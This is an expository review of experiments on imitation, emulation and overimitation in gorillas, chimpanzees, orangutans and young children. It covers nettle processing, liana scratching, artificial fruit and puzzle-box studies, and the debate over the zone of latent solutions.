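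The resulting plan is to pull, then strip and tear off stalks as often as necessary, then clean if necessary, fold and eat. With this plan, the infant could produce P S S T S T C F E, a string it has never seen and so couldn't produce by replaying remembered strings. But the letters alone don't show why the mother cleans only some handfuls. To learn that, the infant would also have to notice the debris.

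In Byrne's account, the elements can be either actions that the observer can already perform or visible states of the plant, such as leaves without stalks. If they are states, the infant has a list of subgoals and must find its own way to reach each one, while if they are actions, it can use its own version of each. Either way, gorillas would share the stages but have individual grips. Byrne sees no point in arguing over whether the infant imitates or emulates, because an ordered series of changes to a plant doesn't occur without the behaviour that causes it. Imitation and emulation still differ in Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's scheme, because they require different dissimilarity measures.

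String parsing requires many clear views of the same task, which a young gorilla gets by following its mother as she feeds. Byrne uses this to explain why apes often fail to imitate in laboratories, where they may see only a few demonstrations. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can always say that the ape needed to see more. Alissandrakis and colleagues, whose ALICE system draws partly on the theory, call it "highly underspecified" as a mechanism. Byrne lists the clues but does not say how to weigh them when they conflict, as they do in the sixth string.

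An experiment with three-year-old children shows a limit of string parsing. In *Indices of program-level comprehension* (1998), Want and Harris describe a horizontal tube with a trap partway along it. A child has to push an object out with a stick, and the object falls into the trap if the stick goes in at the wrong end. Some children saw only a correct demonstration, while others saw the demonstrator put the stick in the wrong end first and then succeed from the other end. An observer relying on string parsing alone should treat the false start as part of the sequence. The children who saw it left it out, and they retrieved the object more often than those who had seen no mistake. They seem to have learned something about how the trap works.

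### Nettles in the zoo

Byrne and Russon had no gorillas that had grown up without demonstrators. Tomasello (1998), in *Emulation learning and cultural learning*, guessed that zoo gorillas would develop the same techniques if given the same plants, because the plants themselves create the problem each animal has to solve. Bauer (1998), in *If it is inevitable, it need not be imitated*, likewise argued that convincing examples of imitation must involve sequences that are arbitrary from the animal's point of view.

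Tomasello later helped test his guess. Tennie, Hedwig and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Study of Nettle Feeding in Captive Gorillas*, gave European nettles to 12 western lowland gorillas in Leipzig, Arnhem and Stuttgart. Wild gorillas of this species are not known to eat nettles. All but Mutasi, a 12-year-old female in Stuttgart, had come across nettles before. She had lived all her life in a zoo with tiled enclosures, where the keepers had never provided nettles.

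Ten of the gorillas ate the nettles. Each of those at Leipzig and Arnhem usually followed the order that Tennie and colleagues also find in the wild: get hold of the plant, gather leaves, process the handful and put it in the mouth. Another gorilla, Mutasi, followed this order in 7 of her 22 recorded handfuls and skipped the processing in 13. The Leipzig gorillas also skipped it when they ate willow, which has a similar structure but no stings, so they seem to process nettles because of the stings. Of 15 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, only two ate any nettles, and neither processed them. Tennie and colleagues conclude that the stages come mainly from a genetic predisposition and each gorilla's own experience with the plant, and that social learning has at most a minor role.

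Mutasi is the crucial case because the other four Leipzig gorillas had come from Arnhem and could have brought a technique with them. But she was only one animal, and she ate among her group. Some of the others may have encountered nettles elsewhere, so she may have had some demonstrators.

How finely Tennie and colleagues scored the behaviour matters even more. They sorted the actions into four categories, counting both tearing off stalks and folding as processing. They did not score loops or the coordination of the two hands, and they left cleaning out of the main sequence. They had practical reasons, such as giving the gorillas only a few clean stems, which left little need for cleaning or loops. But four categories allow few possible orders, because a gorilla can hardly eat a handful before gathering it. Mutasi's behaviour shows that a gorilla may need little or no demonstration to match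 this coarse plan, but it does not show whether she could have arrived at the full plan with its loops.

The zoo gorillas' finer actions differed from those of mountain gorillas. None twisted or levered off the stalks as mountain gorillas do, although Mutasi removed them by a method of her own, and none folded the leaves in quite the same way. Tennie and colleagues accept that mountain gorillas might learn these actions from one another, but suggest that differences between the plants may also explain the contrast. The European nettle has equal numbers of stings on both sides of its leaves, and its sting is much milder than that of the African nettle, which stung the biologist George Schaller through two layers of clothing.

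Byrne, Hobaiter and Klailova replied with a study of another zoo group. *Local traditions in gorilla manual skill* (2011) reports that western gorillas at Port Lympne in Kent had developed a group-wide habit of eating nettles, using two techniques. It compares them with the mountain gorillas in Rwanda and concludes that gorillas learn the organization of behaviour by observation. The two populations used similar actions, and both had multi-step techniques. The critics had asked for a comparison between groups, but gorillas in Kent and Rwanda eat different nettles, so a difference in technique could still come from the plant. Two groups that used different techniques on the same nettle would be better evidence.

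Whiten and van de Waal's (2018) review, *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development*, describes field studies in which young orangutans brought their faces close to their mothers' hands. They did this more when the mother's food processing was complex, and they usually handled the same kind of item within the next hour. This suggests that they learn from watching, but they could be learning only which foods to practise on and then discovering the stages themselves.

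### Steps that could go in another order

To test whether an imitator copies a sequence, an experimenter needs a task that can be done in more than one order. Andrew Whiten and Deborah Custance designed an "artificial fruit" for this purpose, a box with food inside and several fastenings that the animal must remove. The experimenter can remove the fastenings in different orders, and the animal can open the box without following the order it saw.

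In *How imitators represent the imitated*, Whiten reports that chimpanzees copied the order to a statistically significant degree. Byrne adds that the effect was not large and emerged gradually over repeated demonstrations. The evidence from gorillas is weaker. In *Imitative learning by captive western lowland gorillas* (2001), Stoinski, Wrate and colleagues had six gorillas watch a person remove three fastenings from an artificial fruit. Tennie and colleagues cite this experiment when they say that nobody has yet seen gorillas use program-level imitation under controlled conditions.

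Some of the chimpanzees saw a demonstrator remove the far bolt, the near bolt, the pin and then the handle, and they tended to follow the same order. Whiten calls this sequence imitation. He argues that it falls short of program-level imitation because it doesn't show that the chimpanzees copied how the steps were grouped. They might have learned "both bolts, then the pin, then the handle", or just four steps in a row. Whiten suggests also demonstrating the order far bolt, pin, handle, near bolt, which separates the bolts. A chimpanzee that still removed the bolts together would be imposing its own grouping instead of copying the demonstrator's.

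A hypothetical box shows how an experimenter could separate grouping from order. The box has a bolt and a pin on its left side and another bolt and pin on its right. One demonstrator finishes one side before starting the other: left bolt, left pin, right bolt, right pin. Another does both bolts before the pins: left bolt, right bolt, left pin, right pin. An imitator who has seen the first demonstrator might start on the right: right bolt, right pin, left bolt, left pin. Every step is then in a different position, but the steps are still grouped by side. If imitators regularly kept the grouping they had seen while changing the order, that would be good evidence that they had copied the hierarchy. In 2006, Whiten and three colleagues reported that young children do imitate hierarchical structure.

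### A disabled chimpanzee's way of scratching

Cases in which the copied behaviour is useless to the imitator also avoid the objection that the task dictates the technique. *Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual* (Hobaiter and Byrne, 2010) describes one from the Budongo Forest in Uganda, where snares have injured many chimpanzees. Tinka, a male of about 49, had almost completely paralysed hands and a chronic skin complaint. To scratch himself, he gripped a liana (a woody climbing plant) with his toes, pulled it tight and rubbed his body back and forth against it, much as a person uses a towel on their back.

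Between 2007 and 2009, Hobaiter and Byrne filmed seven healthy young chimpanzees doing the same, in 21 bouts. These chimpanzees could scratch with their hands, so they had no obvious need for a liana. Nobody had reported the technique at this site or at other long-term research sites, so it is unlikely that all seven developed it independently.

All seven lived in the part of the forest that Tinka used. Young chimpanzees travel with their mothers, so Hobaiter and Byrne used the mothers' records to estimate how often each youngster was near him. In 2008, mothers whose young used the technique spent an average of 195 hours in the same party as Tinka, compared with 78 hours for mothers whose young did not. Once, a juvenile called Zed used the technique just after watching Tinka.

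The young chimpanzees did not copy Tinka's exact movements. Of the 18 bouts clearly visible on video, 13 had all three of his steps: grip the liana, pull it tight and rub. In the other five, the chimpanzee tightened the liana by pushing it with the back of a hand or wrist. Tinka always tightened it with a foot, but the youngsters used a hand in 15 bouts, and in the other three a young female, Karo, used a hand and a foot together. Hobaiter and Byrne conclude that this was program-level imitation.

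Scratching with a liana is better evidence of social learning than nettle preparation, because the technique probably began with one known individual, Tinka. It is weaker evidence that the young chimpanzees copied the order of the steps, since a chimpanzee has to take hold of a liana before pulling it, and a slack liana is little use for scratching. Hobaiter and Byrne think it unlikely that the youngsters learned from Tinka only that a liana becomes rigid under tension, because young chimpanzees climb and play on lianas all the time and would discover this themselves. But if they already knew how to make a liana rigid, they may have needed to learn from Tinka only that they could scratch themselves on one.

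## Chimpanzees and children shown how to use a tool

The young chimpanzees of Budongo saw Tinka's movements and their effect at the same time, so nobody can tell which they learned from. An experimenter can show two groups different methods of getting the same reward. If each group then uses the method it saw, its members must have learned something about the method, not only that the reward was available.

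Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello (1993), in *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, used this design with chimpanzees and two-year-old children. Each faced a rake and an attractive object out of reach. The rake worked poorly with its prongs down and better with them up. In each species, one group watched a person use the rake with its prongs down, another watched her use it with its prongs up, and a third saw no demonstration.

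The children copied the demonstrator's method, even when it was the less efficient one. The 15 chimpanzees, aged between four and eight, behaved the same whichever method they had seen. They did not copy the demonstrator when she flipped the rake from prongs down to prongs up. But chimpanzees that had seen either demonstration did better than those that had seen none.

The chimpanzees must have learned something by watching, because they did better than chimpanzees that saw no demonstration. But they can't have learned the demonstrator's method, because it made no difference which method they saw. Nagell and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees had attended to the result and to how the tool works in general, which is emulation, while the children had attended to what the demonstrator did, which is imitation.

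Other apes gave similar results. In *Observational learning of tool-use by young chimpanzees* (1987), Tomasello, Davis-Dasilva and colleagues had already found that young chimpanzees learned to rake in food with a T-shaped bar after watching a trained chimpanzee, but did not pick up the two-step technique she used when the food was stuck. In *The social learning of tool use by orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus)*, Call and Tomasello showed eight orangutans one way of using a rake and eight others another way, and the two groups behaved identically. In a later test, they hid the food and the working end of a tool, so that orangutans saw only what the demonstrator did with the other end. These orangutans did no better than others that had seen no demonstration.

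The rake experiment has two weaknesses. First, all the demonstrators were human, so only the children were watching a member of their own species. Second, flipping the rake changes the position of both the tool and the hands, so a child who ignored the hands but matched every position of the rake would flip it too. In terms of Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's formula, the chimpanzees matched the final state and ignored an intermediate one. The children may have matched actions, or they may just have matched more states than the chimpanzees did.

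### Separating actions from results

Experimenters have developed several ways to find out whether an observer is copying the demonstrator's movements or their effects. Each leaves something uncertain.

| Method | What the observer sees | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Two-action test | One of two methods that earn the same reward | The methods may also move the object in different ways |
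| Ghost demonstration | The object moves, but no agent is visible | The observer may need a demonstrator to take an interest or to see a goal |
| End state only | The finished result | The observer may need to see how the object changed |
| Action only | The movements without their usual result | A failed attempt also shows what doesn't work, and may reveal the demonstrator's goal |

Whiten's artificial fruit is a two-action test as well as a test of sequence. Some chimpanzees saw a person poke the bolts out of the box, and others saw him twist them and pull them out. The chimpanzees tended to use the method they had seen, and Whiten took this as evidence that they copied actions. Tomasello objected that they might have learned only a fact about the box, that its bolts can twist. Whiten later replied that some chimpanzees at an African sanctuary, after watching a person poke the bolts, poked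 them back and forth repeatedly. Since the bolts had not moved back and forth in the demonstration, these chimpanzees seemed to be copying the poking itself.

Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, make the same objection to a well-known experiment with a blocked food chute. One chimpanzee demonstrator lifted the block with a stick, and another pushed it back with the stick. An observer who wanted only to make the block move the same way would have to use the stick much as the demonstrator did, and so would look like an imitator. They suggest calling such a test a "two-actions/two-results task".

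One remedy is for demonstrators to add a style of movement that does not affect the object. Tennie and colleagues say that studies of birds, dogs and marmosets have done this, but that most of the studies that found copying in great apes did not.

In a ghost demonstration, the observer sees the object move but sees no one acting on it, so an observer that reproduces what the object did cannot be copying anyone's movements. Three such experiments with chimpanzees had different results. In one, the chimpanzees learned from neither the ghost demonstration nor a live demonstrator. In another, they learned only from the live demonstrator. In the third, they learned from both, but less from the ghost demonstration, and only on the first trial.

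Whiten regards the failures as evidence against emulation, since an emulator should be able to learn from the object's movement alone. Tennie and colleagues point out that chimpanzees learned from a ghost demonstration only when another chimpanzee was present. A chimpanzee that was alone, or that saw no one who seemed to want something, may have had little reason to care that a door had slid open. Both explanations fit the three results.

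An experimenter also cannot be sure that observers of a ghost demonstration see no agent. In *The Ghosts in the Computer*, Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford (2011) asked four-year-olds to touch three pictures on a screen in a set order. A child who guesses will get the order right about one time in six. For the ghost demonstration, the computer flashed a border around each picture in turn. About half of the children who had practised the task beforehand got the order right at the first attempt, but only about one in ten of those who had not practised did, which is no better than guessing. Other children without practice watched a person touch the pictures, and half of them succeeded.

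Nearly all of this variation was related to practice and having a person to watch. The children attributed agency to the computer in every version of the ghost demonstration, even after the experimenter had described it as a machine, but those who did so more strongly did not learn significantly more. An animal that fails with a ghost demonstration may therefore be able to emulate but not know the apparatus well enough to understand what it has seen.

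### A tube that opens in two ways

One experiment tested 50 chimpanzees and 48 children aged about two and a half, using full demonstrations, failed attempts and finished results with the same object. The researchers made the object, a plastic tube with a cap on each end, by gluing two shorter tubes together, so it could be opened by pulling off a cap or breaking it in the middle. They divided the chimpanzees and the children into four conditions.

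| Condition | What the observer saw | Chimpanzees | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | A demonstrator opening two tubes | 13 | 12 |
| Action only | A demonstrator trying and failing to open a tube that would not come apart | 12 | 12 |
| End state only | Two tubes that were already open | 12 | 12 |
| Baseline | Nothing | 13 | 12 |

In the first three conditions, about half the observers saw the method or result for the caps, and the rest saw the one for the middle of the tube. Trained chimpanzees demonstrated for the chimpanzees, and a woman demonstrated for the children, adding her own style. She twisted the caps with large wrist movements, though a straight pull would have removed them. She broke the tube by pushing up the middle with her thumbs, though hitting it against something would also have worked.

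Most of the chimpanzees opened the tube in every condition, including the baseline, and seeing a demonstration did not make them faster. However, what they saw affected where they opened it. Those that had found open tubes tended to open theirs in the same place. Those that had watched a failed attempt tended to open theirs in a different place from the one the demonstrator had tried, for example breaking the tube in the middle if the demonstrator had struggled with the caps. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant. The chimpanzees that saw a full demonstration fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group.

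Only two of the ten chimpanzees that opened the tube after a full demonstration used the demonstrator's action, as did one of the eight that succeeded after seeing a failed attempt. The frequency of these matches did not differ significantly from chance, which the researchers estimated by randomly pairing the demonstrators' actions with those of chimpanzees that had seen no demonstrator.

When unsuccessful attempts were also counted, 48% of the chimpanzees in the first three conditions used the demonstrated action at some point, compared with about 15% in the baseline. This difference is not good evidence of copying, because chimpanzees that had seen only open tubes, and so had no actions to copy, did not differ significantly from those that had watched a demonstrator. Perhaps any chimpanzee that knows the tube opens will try the obvious actions.

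The children opened the tube more often if they had watched the woman, and it made no difference whether she had succeeded. Finding open tubes helped them no more than seeing nothing. Only one child broke the tube in the middle, apparently because the others were reluctant to break things. Several who had seen the woman bend it tried bending it gently before taking off a cap.

When the researchers counted attempts, 14 of the 15 children who twisted or bent the tube (93%) had used the action they saw. Among all 22 children whose actions the researchers could score after a demonstration, 14 (64%) used the demonstrated action. The estimate for children who had seen no actions was 33%, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. There is strong evidence that children copied the choice between twisting and bending, but the evidence that they copied actions instead of doing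 something else is weaker than the 93% figure suggests.

The researchers concluded that the chimpanzees mainly copied results, while the children copied actions and goals. The children in the action-only condition had never seen an open tube but opened theirs as often as those who had. They seem to have understood what the woman was trying to do. If they had only learned that tubes open, seeing open tubes would have helped the other children as well.

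The chimpanzees that watched failed attempts may have understood the demonstrator's goal and tried a better way of achieving it, which would be goal emulation. Or they may have learned only that the tube didn't open where she was pulling. This condition was also less controlled than the children's version, because the chimpanzee demonstrators tried other actions when their usual one failed, whereas the woman demonstrating for the children repeated the same action five times.

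The two species also differed in age, since the children were toddlers and the chimpanzees averaged 11 or 12 years old, with the oldest about 40. Young apes might copy actions more readily than adults. The tube was also so easy for the chimpanzees that they had little need of a demonstrator's method.

### Spitting water and pouring it

Tennie and colleagues chose a harder task. They fixed a transparent tube, 25 cm long and open at the top, to the mesh of a cage and dropped a peanut to the bottom, where a chimpanzee couldn't reach it. To get the peanut, the chimpanzee had to fetch water from a drinker by mouth and spit it into the tube until the peanut floated up. In an earlier experiment, only 7 of 44 chimpanzees had thought of this, all in their first or second trial.

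The 27 chimpanzees that received demonstrations had already failed the task between two and ten times. Thirteen of them then watched another chimpanzee spit water into the tube and take the peanut. The other 14 watched a person pour water into the tube from a bottle, after which a chimpanzee that did not know how to solve the task took the peanut. This second group also had company and saw the reward being taken, but they had no bottle, so they could reproduce the result only with an action they had not seen, such as spitting.

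Five of the 13 chimpanzees that had watched spitting succeeded, and so did 3 of the 14 that had watched pouring. Both groups did significantly better than before the demonstrations and did not differ significantly from each other. Tennie and colleagues conclude that the demonstration's results, perhaps together with the demonstrator's goal, were enough for the chimpanzees to work out the action themselves.

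Three chimpanzees succeeded after seeing the bottle, which is good evidence that chimpanzees can emulate in this way. The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence that seeing the spitting added nothing. The success rate was 38% in the group that saw the spitting and 21% in the group that didn't, and with so few animals the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of that size.

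The evidence is mixed on how well chimpanzees learn from end states. In the tube experiment, they learned from objects that someone had already opened. But in the earlier peanut experiment, chimpanzees that found some water already in the tube did no better than those that found it dry. Tennie and colleagues suggest that for a difficult task, a chimpanzee may need to see the water rise. They did not test a tube that was already full, so seeing one might have helped as much as seeing the pouring.

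An observer that sees the water rise in stages has more states to match than one that sees only the final level. The intermediate levels may help it, as the extra subgoal helped the rook in chessworld.

### Reinventing and copying

Claudio Tennie and his colleagues have built a general theory on results like these. They call the behaviours that individuals of a species could invent on their own the zone of latent solutions. In their view, apes learn from one another, but what they learn makes them more likely to invent a behaviour without teaching them its form. A chimpanzee that sees another fishing for termites learns that termites are available and that sticks are involved in getting them, then works out the movements for itself. Since all chimpanzees have similar bodies and abilities, they tend to arrive at similar movements, and the result looks like copying.

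The theory predicts that apes can invent a behaviour they have never seen. Tennie tested this with nettles and zoo gorillas, and other captive apes have since reinvented several behaviours that researchers had thought apes had to copy. If the theory is right and apes cannot copy actions they could not invent themselves, their skills cannot build up over generations into something no individual could have devised, as human technology has.

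Cracking nuts with stones is a difficult case for the theory. The animal has to put a nut on an anvil, lift a hammer and bring it down on the nut. Only a few wild populations do this, and some field researchers think that the young must imitate their mothers. Neadle, Bandini and Tennie (2020), in *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees*, gave nuts and tools to chimpanzees at Twycross Zoo in England that had never seen nut-cracking. They gave no demonstration at first, then added information in stages, including a ghost demonstration and finally a person cracking nuts in front of the chimpanzees.

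None of the 13 chimpanzees cracked a nut with a tool at any stage. Since even a full demonstration didn't teach them to do it, the ghost demonstration can't show whether seeing the tools move is enough for learning. Neadle and colleagues accept that the experiment does not decide between the two theories. They suspect that the chimpanzees were too old. Wild chimpanzees seem to learn nut-cracking between the ages of about three and a half and ten, and the youngest at Twycross was ten.

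It is also easier to show that a behaviour lies within the zone of latent solutions than to show that it lies outside. One untaught ape that cracks a nut proves that nut-cracking is within the zone, but a thousand that fail do not prove the opposite, because they may have been unlucky, uninterested or too old. Fewer than a fifth of the chimpanzees that tried the floating peanut task solved it before the demonstrations, so a behaviour can be within the zone even if most apes fail to invent it.

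Whiten agrees that apes often emulate. In the artificial fruit experiments, chimpanzees that had seen a person turn a handle often pulled it out instead. But he thinks apes also copy actions, though less accurately than children, and switch between emulating and copying depending on the task. When an easier method is available, an ape that ignores the demonstrator's movements may be making a sensible choice, so its behaviour is weak evidence of whether it could have copied them.

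Evidence that apes can copy actions comes from "do as I do" tests. A trainer teaches an ape to copy a set of familiar actions on command, then demonstrates new ones. Many of the test actions, such as touching the back of the head, have no effect on any object, so the ape has no result to emulate. Custance, Whiten and a colleague trained two young chimpanzees on 15 actions and tested them on 48 more. Observers who did not know what the chimpanzees had seen recognized 13 of the new actions in one chimpanzee's responses and 17 in the other's.

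In *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, Subiaul (2016) gives a higher figure for these chimpanzees, reporting that they copied nearly half the demonstrated actions. He also describes Chantek, an orangutan taught to use signs. Chantek correctly copied actions that involved touching a part of the body 67% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of action, even when he couldn't see his own hand.

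"Do as I do" tests are evidence of what apes can learn to do with training, but Tennie and colleagues do not regard the trained apes as representative, because wild apes have no human trainers. They put more weight on an experiment in which untrained chimpanzees watched another chimpanzee earn food by making a new begging gesture. None of the observers adopted the gesture, although they stood to gain food too.

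Whiten's other main evidence comes from groups of untrained apes. Whiten and van de Waal explain that researchers teach one member of each group a different way of getting food from the same device, then watch which method spreads. The groups end up using different methods, and the differences persist along chains in which each learner becomes the next demonstrator. In the wild, young female chimpanzees, but not young males, insert their stems into termite mounds to about the same depth as their mothers do. The males watch their mothers less than the females do.

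These differences are hard to explain if each ape learns only that food is available, since every group would learn the same thing. They are easier to explain if apes copy what the tool or device does. In the chute experiment, one of these group experiments, the block moved differently in each group. Tennie and colleagues also consider many of the differences trivial, such as whether a group moves a lever to the left or to the right. If an ape could easily invent both methods, the demonstrator only has to make one more likely.

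Subiaul's comparison of apes with children suggests how the two sides might be reconciled. He reviewed studies of apes that people had raised or trained, which he expected to be the best imitators. These apes copied familiar actions fairly well. They copied spinning or twirling an object significantly more than apes raised by their own mothers did, although children aged 30 months were almost twice as accurate. The human-reared apes did better than the children at brushing and wiping up foam, perhaps because the apes had done it before. They did poorly with new actions, new uses of tools and gestures that involved no object.

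If an ape mainly copies actions it can already perform, then Whiten is right that it copies, but what it copies lies inside Tennie's zone. Researchers still disagree about how often seeing an action affects which familiar action an ape chooses, and about whether apes can ever learn a new action by watching. Subiaul warns that the second question is hard to settle because a trial without a demonstration, even one lasting days, almost certainly underestimates what an animal can already do.

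In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported an experiment that gave chimpanzees much more time. They left a puzzle box with two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 chimpanzees in all. To get food, a chimpanzee had to find a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and let the drawer close. None solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned to operate the box. The way the solution spread suggested that these 14 had learned by watching.

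The experiment is evidence that chimpanzees can learn from others a skill they are very unlikely to invent themselves. Defenders of the zone of latent solutions can reply that three months is a short time in a chimpanzee's life, and that a larger population might have included an inventor. Their theory always allows this reply, but it becomes less convincing as the number of failures to invent the skill grows.

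The experiment is less informative about whether apes copy actions. An observer could have learned that the ball goes into the open drawer and found its own way of holding the drawer and the ball. This would still be emulation, but with more states to match.

Tennie and colleagues describe a more direct test. A demonstrator would walk on its hands to a hole and then push a stick into it with a foot. The stick would have the same effect if the animal walked up normally and used a hand, so an ape that did it the demonstrator's way would have to be copying actions. It would be acting like the children who twisted the caps of the tube when they could have pulled them straight off.

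## Children who copy useless steps on a puzzle box

The children who twisted the caps off the tube copied an awkward way of doing something necessary, but children also copy steps that contribute nothing to the result, even when they can see this. Psychologists call this overimitation. Horner and Whiten (2005) first tested for it systematically in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. They wanted to know whether apes and children copy less of a demonstration when they can see how a device works.

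### A box with a useless hole

Horner and Whiten built two boxes with the same structure, one clear and one opaque. Each had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and another in the front, covered by a small door. The reward lay at the bottom of a tube behind the door. A barrier under the top hole stopped anything inserted there from reaching the tube.

A person demonstrated the following steps:

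1. She hit the bolt three times with a metal rod, then pushed or dragged it out of the way.
2. She put the rod into the top hole, where it hit the barrier.
3. She lifted the door or slid it aside.
4. She put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the reward.

Only the last two steps were necessary. With the clear box, an observer could see the barrier stop the rod. The tube was opaque in both boxes, so an observer could not ignore the demonstration and aim for visible food.

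Horner and Whiten tested 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four at nurseries in Scotland. Each participant saw three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of two further attempts, then repeated the procedure with the other box. Half began with the opaque box and half with the clear one. The researchers counted how often each participant put the rod into either hole and calculated the share of insertions that went into the useless one.

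| Participants | Opaque box (median) | Clear box (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box used the top hole much less once they could see inside. Those that began with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole and kept ignoring it when the box was opaque. Horner and Whiten suggest that these chimpanzees applied what they had learned from the clear box. But they had just earned several rewards without the top hole, so they may have had no reason to start using it.

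The children often put the rod into the top hole of both boxes. A child who put the rod into each hole once would score 50%, so a score of 75% means three useless insertions for every useful one. The measure probably exaggerates the difference between the species a little, because three chimpanzees squashed the food into the tube, and every extra attempt to get it out lowered their score. Those extra attempts can't explain why only the chimpanzees behaved differently with the two boxes.

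In later tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could touch the food over one that couldn't, and usually avoided a rake if a transparent barrier blocked its path to the food. So they probably understood why the top hole of the clear box was useless.

Horner and Whiten conclude that chimpanzees emulate when they can see what causes what, and imitate when they can't. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, the chimpanzees with the opaque box matched more subgoals. It is less clear whether they also matched the demonstrator's movements. Clay and Tennie, in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?* (2018), point out that these chimpanzees already knew how to use sticks, so they may have copied only where the rod went. The chimpanzees also tended to open the door the way they had seen, but lifting and sliding move the door differently, so they may have copied the door's movement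 rather than the demonstrator's, which is the usual weakness of a two-action test. Most of them didn't remove the bolt, because they found a gap behind it big enough for the rod.

### When a doubtful step is worth copying

An invented example shows why a learner might use causal information to decide how much detail to copy. Suppose a step takes 5 seconds to copy, and leaving out a necessary step makes the attempt fail and wastes 60 seconds. Let p be the probability that the step is necessary, given what the learner can see. Copying the step always takes 5 seconds, while leaving it out wastes 60p seconds on average.

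| What the learner can see | p | Cost of copying | Average cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing inside the box | 50% | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Part of the mechanism | 10% | 5 seconds | 6 seconds |
| A barrier that stops the rod | 1% | 5 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

Copying takes less time on average whenever p is more than 5/60, or about 8%. A fine match therefore protects a learner who cannot see how the box works, but wastes time if the learner can. The threshold falls as failed attempts take longer. If a failed attempt took ten minutes, it would be worth copying a step with only a 1% chance of being necessary.

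The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box behaved roughly in line with this calculation, but the children did not, unless it leaves something out. Psychologists have proposed several explanations. The children may have believed that p was high even when the box was clear. Skipping a step may have had a social downside for them, such as breaking a rule or losing the demonstrator's goodwill. Or they may have followed a general policy of copying adults instead of estimating p for each step.

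### Children may think the step is necessary

Lyons, Young and Keil, who introduced the term "overimitation", argue in *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007) that the demonstration changes what children believe about the object. In their view, a child who sees an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically assumes that every deliberate action helps to make it work. This assumption helps children learn about devices with hidden mechanisms, but it misleads them when an adult adds useless steps on purpose.

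Lyons and colleagues tried to discourage children aged three to five from copying useless steps. During training, an adult took toy dinosaurs out of familiar containers and added pointless actions, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked the children which actions had been necessary and praised them for spotting the silly ones. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again adding a useless step. He told each child to get it out "however you want" and left the room.

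The children still performed the useless step far more often than children who had received the same training but had not seen him open the object. Among those who had seen him open it, the children who had done best in the training copied the step as often as the rest.

Lyons and colleagues then made copying even less attractive. They told the children that the experiment was over, and the adult, pretending to be in a hurry, asked each child to check whether the turtles were back inside. Copying did not fall significantly for two of the three objects. It fell for the third, but the children still used the useless part four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration.

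In another experiment, the adult warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. They copied the useless steps about as much as children who got no warning. However, Lyons and colleagues divided the 29 children between two objects, so they could have missed a moderate effect of the warning.

Their best evidence for a causal explanation comes from an object in two halves. The adult did something useless to one half, then took the turtle out of the other. Children often copied the useless step when a connector joined the halves, but without one they did it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. If children copied only for fun or to please the adult, they should have copied in both cases. The difference suggests they copied the step only if it could conceivably have affected the turtle.

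Lyons and colleagues also examined how closely the children copied the adult's movements. With one object, the adult turned a wire basket unnecessarily, and some children saw the adult do this using an awkward handle near the basket's centre. Of those who copied the turn, 78% used an easier grip. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children copy the sequence of changes to the object but can choose a better way to make each change. Overimitation can therefore mean reproducing unnecessary changes to an object without matching every action the adult used to make them.

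There is good evidence that children copy steps they know are useless, which counts against the causal explanation. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) used familiar objects that needed little causal reasoning. Even so, 62% of the children overimitated at least once, and older children did so more. Children who had copied a useless action then rated it as sillier than children who had left it out did. Because they rated the actions after performing the task, a few may have discovered that an action was useless by doing it, but this is unlikely with objects they already knew.

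Causal confusion may still contribute to this copying. In Horner and Whiten's experiment, the demonstrator used the same rod in the useless hole and the useful one, which may have made the useless insertion look functional. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) cites an experiment in which children copied less when the demonstrator used different tools for the useless and useful actions.

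### Children may think the step is a rule

A child may know that a step has no mechanical effect and still think that people are supposed to do it, as people clink glasses before drinking. According to Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), a child with this normative view would expect everyone to do the step and regard leaving it out as a mistake.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which a child learns a sequence with a useless step and then watches a puppet leave it out. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues report in *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies, that children often object and call the puppet's behaviour wrong. They object more when the adult presented the sequence as a convention rather than as a way of getting something. A child who thought the step was mechanically necessary might also correct the puppet, but some children keep objecting after the puppet has achieved the result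 without it.

Some researchers compare the useless steps to rituals, which people perform in a fixed way without expecting each part to have a physical effect. Preschool children copy more exactly when the objects end up as they started, so that the actions have no visible result. In a 2015 experiment, Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins had an adult perform the useless actions after the goal had been achieved. Children still often copied them, though they probably did not think the actions helped to achieve the goal.

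The normative explanation would be weaker if children copied a useless step but did not mind when others skipped it. Lyons's team also found that children tended not to copy actions on a disconnected object, which is a problem for the explanation because a rule could just as easily cover those actions. Hoehl and colleagues reply that the children in that study felt little social pressure, since they were left alone and had been discouraged from silly actions. In other experiments, when the adult stayed in the room, children did copy actions that were physically unconnected to the reward.

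Children can also set aside a rule for a more important one. In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, the useless step meant destroying or losing something the experimenter valued. Children then copied the step less, and their objections to the puppet changed.

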